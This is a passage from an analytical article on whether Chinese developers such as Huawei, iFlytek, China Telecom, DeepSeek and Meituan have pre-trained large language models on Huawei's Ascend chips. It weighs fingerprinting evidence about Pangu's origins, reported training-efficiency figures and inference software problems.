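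The control does not rule out that Huawei and Alibaba happened to start training from the same random numbers. The different tokenizers make this very unlikely, because the same token would have started with different numbers in each model unless the two vocabularies list their shared tokens in the same order.

Some fingerprints are less selective. Zhang also tried REEF, an earlier method that compares the internal activity of two models as they process the same text. For two unrelated models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, REEF gave similarities above 0.8 in some layers, while Zhang's own test found nothing significant.

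Zhang's test also has limits. It treats the two models symmetrically, so it can't show which came first, but Qwen2.5-14B was released about nine months before Pangu Pro MoE. The parts where Zhang reports a match contain at most 8.6 billion of Pangu's 72 billion parameters. Most of the rest are in each layer's 64 routed experts, whose origin is less clear. Still, the result is much stronger evidence than the 0.927 figure, and it is hard to reconcile with Huawei's denial unless Zhang made a serious error. The whole test runs on a single PC within an hour, so anyone can check it for errors.

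### What the dispute means for training on Ascend

If the allegation is true, Huawei could still have trained the model on Ascend chips, but its claim to have pre-trained the model from scratch would be false. Processing 13 trillion tokens takes the same 1.3 × 10^24 operations whether the starting weights are random or come from Qwen, and nobody can identify the training chips from a model's fingerprint.

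If the allegation is true, Pangu Pro MoE's benchmark scores would also be poor evidence that Huawei trained it on anything like 13 trillion tokens. Good scores normally suggest that a developer completed a long and stable pre-training run, because a model that starts from random weights cannot do well without one. A developer that starts from Qwen2.5-14B has a capable model before it does any training of its own.

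The finding does not apply to Pangu Ultra or Pangu Ultra MoE. The best evidence for those runs is their measured training speed, which does not depend on the starting weights. Outsiders could compare the released version of Pangu Ultra MoE with DeepSeek-V3, which has a similar design. That test would be less exact because the two models use lists of different lengths, and Zhang has not worked out accurate probabilities for such pairs.

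Huawei could help settle whether Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Qwen by releasing checkpoints from the first days of training. If Huawei trained the model from scratch, those checkpoints should not match Qwen.

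## iFlytek, China Telecom, DeepSeek and others: who trains on Ascend and who only runs models on it

Huawei's engineers know Ascend better than any customer, so training runs at other companies are a better test of how usable the chips are. iFlytek and China Telecom both say they have pre-trained large models on Ascend, and China Telecom has published a detailed account of its training. DeepSeek runs its models on Ascend, but there is no firm evidence that it has pre-trained one there.

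### iFlytek's Spark models

iFlytek had a stronger reason than most to switch to Huawei, because US sanctions have barred it from buying advanced American chips since October 2019. In October 2023 the two companies launched a shared computing platform. The following January iFlytek released Spark V3.5, which it called the first foundation model trained on a domestic platform, according to TechNode. Blablová and Rahman date the first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware to the same month, and probably mean this one.

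Spark X1, a reasoning model, followed in January 2025. *China releases Spark X1 deep reasoning model* (Liu Jiaxin, 2025) described it as a joint product of iFlytek and Huawei. After an upgrade that April, iFlytek said it had trained X1 entirely with Huawei's technology and that the model matched OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, according to The Star's *No need for Nvidia*.

iFlytek has made many claims about training efficiency, and they are hard to reconcile. In October 2023 it considered the 910B equal to Nvidia's A100, according to Li, in *Chinese AI tech giant iFlytek said Huawei's AI chip Ascend 910B reaches*. In April 2025 its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said that at the end of 2024 the 910B had managed only 20% of Nvidia's efficiency in training reasoning models. He put the new figure at nearly 80%, according to tech360.tv's *iFlytek Showcases AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (2025).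 In another statement he gave 73% of the efficiency of Nvidia's A800, up from 25%, and said that domestic chips added three months to a model's development, according to Jiang, in *iFlytek says using local chips in AI models extends development time*. By November 2025 iFlytek was claiming over 93% of foreign competitors' efficiency for MoE models, according to Taibo's *IFlytek releases Spark X1.5 deep reasoning model* (2025).

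None of these figures is given as a model FLOPs utilization (MFU), and Liu's "efficiency" could mean either speed per chip or MFU. If an A800 uses 40% of its peak of 312 trillion operations per second, it performs about 125 trillion. A 910B with 73% of that speed would perform 91 trillion, or 24% of its usual peak figure. If Liu was comparing MFU instead, the 910B would reach 29%.

According to 界面's *要“用得起”也要“用得好”，科大讯飞为行业重算AI“成本账* (2026), Liu said in October 2026 that a major version that took others three months had often taken iFlytek a year, and that training was now four times as fast. At 73% of Nvidia's efficiency, three months of training would become about four, so lower efficiency alone would not explain a year. Liu may have been thinking of earlier years, or the rest of the time may have gone on failed runs and debugging. He also said that iFlytek had solved the basic problems of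 its latest model, Spark X2.6, over two or three training runs. 澎湃新闻's *科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6及系列产品，推动全国产AI迈向规模化应用* (2026) reports the fourfold gain only for training on very long texts.

iFlytek's main model has stayed the same size for a year. Spark X1.5, released in November 2025, had 293 billion parameters, 30 billion of them active, according to Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils "Spark X1.5" Deep Reasoning Model*. iFlytek released X2 in February 2026, again claiming fully domestic training, according to TMTPost's *iChina's Flytek Launches Spark X2 Large Model*. X2.5 (September 2026) and X2.6 (October) have the same total and active parameter counts as X1.5. iFlytek may therefore have continued training an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

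iFlytek says it trained X2.5 and runs inference on it entirely with domestic computing power (每日经济新闻, *讯飞星火X2.5正式发布，基于全国产算力完成全流程训练及推理*, 2026). It did not name any chipmaker in that announcement, and 界面 reports that iFlytek has also adapted its training to chips from Cambricon and Hygon.

The best-documented models are two much smaller ones, with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, whose weights iFlytek has released. XHToken's *Spark-X2.5* says that iFlytek trained them on Ascend clusters, using about 20 trillion tokens for pre-training. For the larger model, that comes to about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of the total for Huawei's Pangu Ultra. iFlytek gives no chip count, MFU or training logs for these models, and its announcements of the 293-billion-parameter versions don't even include a token count. The evidence that it pre-trained the large models on Ascend therefore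 consists of company statements.

### China Telecom's Xing4

China Telecom has disclosed much more. In December 2025 it presented TeleChat3-MoE, a series of models with 105 billion to more than a trillion parameters, which it says it trained entirely on Ascend. In November 2026 its Xingchen AGI Lab published *TeleChat to Xing4*, a technical report on a newer series. The main model has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and the lab says it pre-trained the model on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards using MindSpore.

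The 910C is fast at multiplying matrices but weaker at reading memory and at vector arithmetic, which works through lists of numbers element by element. Every extra layer adds vector work, such as rescaling values and routing tokens, so the lab compared a design with 60 layers and narrow experts to one with 45 layers and wide experts. The two have almost the same number of expert parameters, because the number of layers times the expert width is the same (60 × 1,536 = 45 × 2,048). The 45-layer design trained about 10% faster. The lab says this design preserved quality, but publishes no scores for the 60-layer version.

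The team also stopped dividing the layers into pipeline stages, to eliminate the idle time they cause. With four stages and eight small batches, chips are idle 3/11 of the time, or 27%. Each chip now stores a slice of every layer. The chips within a supernode, a group joined by fast links, assemble a layer's full weights just before they need them and discard them afterwards. Each supernode has its own complete copy of the model, so only gradients cross the slower links between supernodes.

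The lab measured this and other changes on 1,024 NPUs:

| Setup | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| Pipeline, ordinary schedule | 36.4 |
| Pipeline, interleaved schedule | 34.2 |
| No pipeline | 31.8 |
| No pipeline, less duplicated work in weight updates | 28.9 |
| The same, with selective recomputation | 26.9 |
| The same as the 28.9-second setup, with earlier gradients for the indexer | 24.5 |

The indexer selects which earlier tokens the model attends to. Calculating its gradients layer by layer frees memory sooner and avoids repeated work.

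According to the abstract, removing the pipeline increases throughput by 16.1%, but the gain calculated from the step times is only 14%. The gain over the interleaved schedule, the kind Huawei used for Pangu Ultra, is about 8%.

*TeleChat to Xing4* gives no MFU, but these tests allow a rough estimate. Each step covered 16 sequences of 262,144 tokens, so the fastest setup processed about 171,000 tokens per second. The usual rule puts the MFU at only 2–5%, depending on whether the lab counts a 910C as one NPU or two. That rule is a poor guide for texts this long. In one layer that the lab profiled, the indexer and its training loss took over half of the computing time. The estimate is also of little use for judging training on shorter texts, which can make up nearly all of pre-training. For iFlytek's small models, for example, the long-text stage covered only hundreds of billions of the 20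 trillion tokens.

The team also reserved processor cores on the servers for training and moved background tasks to other cores. Throughput rose by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192, probably because a larger cluster more often has a late server. If each server has eight chips and a one-in-a-thousand chance of being late in any step, 64 servers will have a delay in 6% of steps, and 1,024 servers in 64%. The lab describes an experiment that would separate the effects of the two changes, but reports only the combined result.

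The lab does not disclose the number of training tokens, the length of the run or a loss curve for the 285-billion-parameter model. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much computation pre-training took, or judge from the loss whether pre-training was stable. The report compares losses only once, in an eight-step test of a software change on eight chips.

Some of the most impressive figures come only from the team's livestream in November. The team said the 910C started at 60% of the efficiency of Nvidia hardware with equal computing power and reached 93% after tuning. It also put the cluster's availability above 96%, according to *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) by 量子位, a news site that co-hosted the stream. The 93% is relative to an unspecified Nvidia system. If that system had an MFU of 40%, the Ascend cluster's would be about 37%.

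The control screens in the livestream showed a larger, trillion-parameter model being trained, so they are not direct evidence of the 285-billion-parameter run. According to the team, the larger model had a lower loss than the smaller one but did worse in evaluations. The team traced this to mismatches between the training and inference calculations, in about the second decimal place, which had not hurt the smaller model's results. Engineers had to go through the model layer by layer to reduce the mismatches to 8 × 10^-8. Training data that had caused no trouble in the smaller model also produced spikes in the larger one.

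### DeepSeek's failed training run and its use of Ascend for inference

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 model, on Ascend but could not complete a single successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. James, in Tom's Hardware, lists the reported causes as unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in CANN. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference, where instability and slow links matter less.

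It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, released in preview in April 2026. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Ascend chips did some of the training, but nobody has established that this included pre-training. It also discusses a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. It estimates that this many chips could handle DeepSeek's current inference demand and much of its post-training. By its model, an Nvidia GB300 does the inference work of three to five Ascend chips but the training work of eight to ten, so DeepSeek has good reason to save its Nvidia chips for training.

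Others have trained V4 further on Ascend since DeepSeek finished it. In June 2026, Shenzhen announced a post-training project for the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips. Some headlines called the team Huawei-led, while Feng lists Huawei as one of four partners. Another partner, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, published a technical report in July, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), on post-training the same model on the same type of chip.

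The institute's team raised the MFU from 11.67% to 34.22%. Before that, communication took 52% of the chips' running time. Traffic between experts, the first bottleneck for Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE on the 910B, accounted for only 8%, because CloudMatrix384's fast network links the chips. Passing data between pipeline stages took another 19%, which supports China Telecom's decision to drop pipeline stages. The team also found the attention calculations spent most of their time moving data, while the arithmetic units were largely idle.

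The training specialized V4-Pro in operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport, and raised its average score on four benchmarks from 70.16% to 77.33%. Some of the training was "continued pre-training" on texts from the field, but the team started from DeepSeek's finished weights. This is good evidence that Ascend chips can train a model of this size efficiently, but not that they could have trained it from scratch.

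### Inference has software problems too

Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One graded other models' answers, and the other answered questions about images. Getting both to work took twelve patches to the inference software that supports Ascend. Yu also had to turn off several speed optimizations because they caused crashes or wrong results.

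The most dangerous bug corrupted the answers without producing an error message. It occurred when Yu split the image model into two stages and the software merged several data streams that should have stayed separate. Other faults appeared only under sustained load, when invalid memory accesses on the chips crashed the service. Yu set up a program to check the service every 30 seconds and restart it when necessary.

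Throughput for the grading model peaked at about four simultaneous request streams. With six, each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed. Both models eventually worked, and the image model matched or exceeded its reference scores on two benchmarks. The study covers only one server and one line of software versions. Yu gives no throughput figures for the same work on Nvidia chips, so it is unclear how much of the trouble is specific to Ascend. DeepSeek has a far larger fleet, so it can spread the engineering work across more hardware. It released its production code for inference on Ascend in early December 2026, according to a headline listed beside ITBear's *中国电信公开285B模型训练方法 昇腾集群承担核心算力* (2026).

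### LongCat-2.0 and China's top models

Huawei said in September 2026 that developers had trained more than 40 models natively on Ascend, according to 量子位. It is unclear from this count how many developers pre-trained their models on Ascend, or whether any of the models were among China's best. Two models are relevant to Shen's statement in June 2026 that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips.

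The first is LongCat-2.0, which the delivery company Meituan announced the same month. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active on average, and Meituan says it trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens with over 50,000 domestic chips. That works out to about 1.0 × 10^25 operations, nearly as many as for Pangu Ultra. Meituan also says the run had no unrecoverable loss spikes and never returned to an earlier checkpoint.

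Meituan did not name the chipmaker but said that each chip had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. From this, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham infer a 64-gigabyte chip of the Ascend 910B class or something comparable. The inference is plausible but not conclusive. Hygon's K100, which the *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes in an account of training an image generator, also has 64 gigabytes. Each of the two dies in a 910C has 64 gigabytes too, so that chip would also fit if Meituan counted dies.

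Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the run took about 33 days, assuming the 30% MFU that Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE. By the simple rule, however, that model's published speed implies only about half as many operations per second, which would double the estimate. Meituan has not disclosed the run's duration, MFU or failure rate. In third-party tests, LongCat-2.0 performed about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models.

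Xing4 is a stronger counterexample, since China Telecom names both the chip and the training stage. The company released the weights of the 285-billion-parameter model as Xing4.1-Preview. In November 2026 the benchmark SuperCLUE ranked it joint third for agent tasks, 0.4 points behind the leader. It also ranked third for coding, ten points ahead of a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Shen's statement was defensible in June, when the main possible counterexample was LongCat-2.0, whose chipmaker was unknown. The statement is now out of date if third place on SuperCLUE makes Xing4.1-Preview a top model. It may still hold for DeepSeek and for Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham believe both companies still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.
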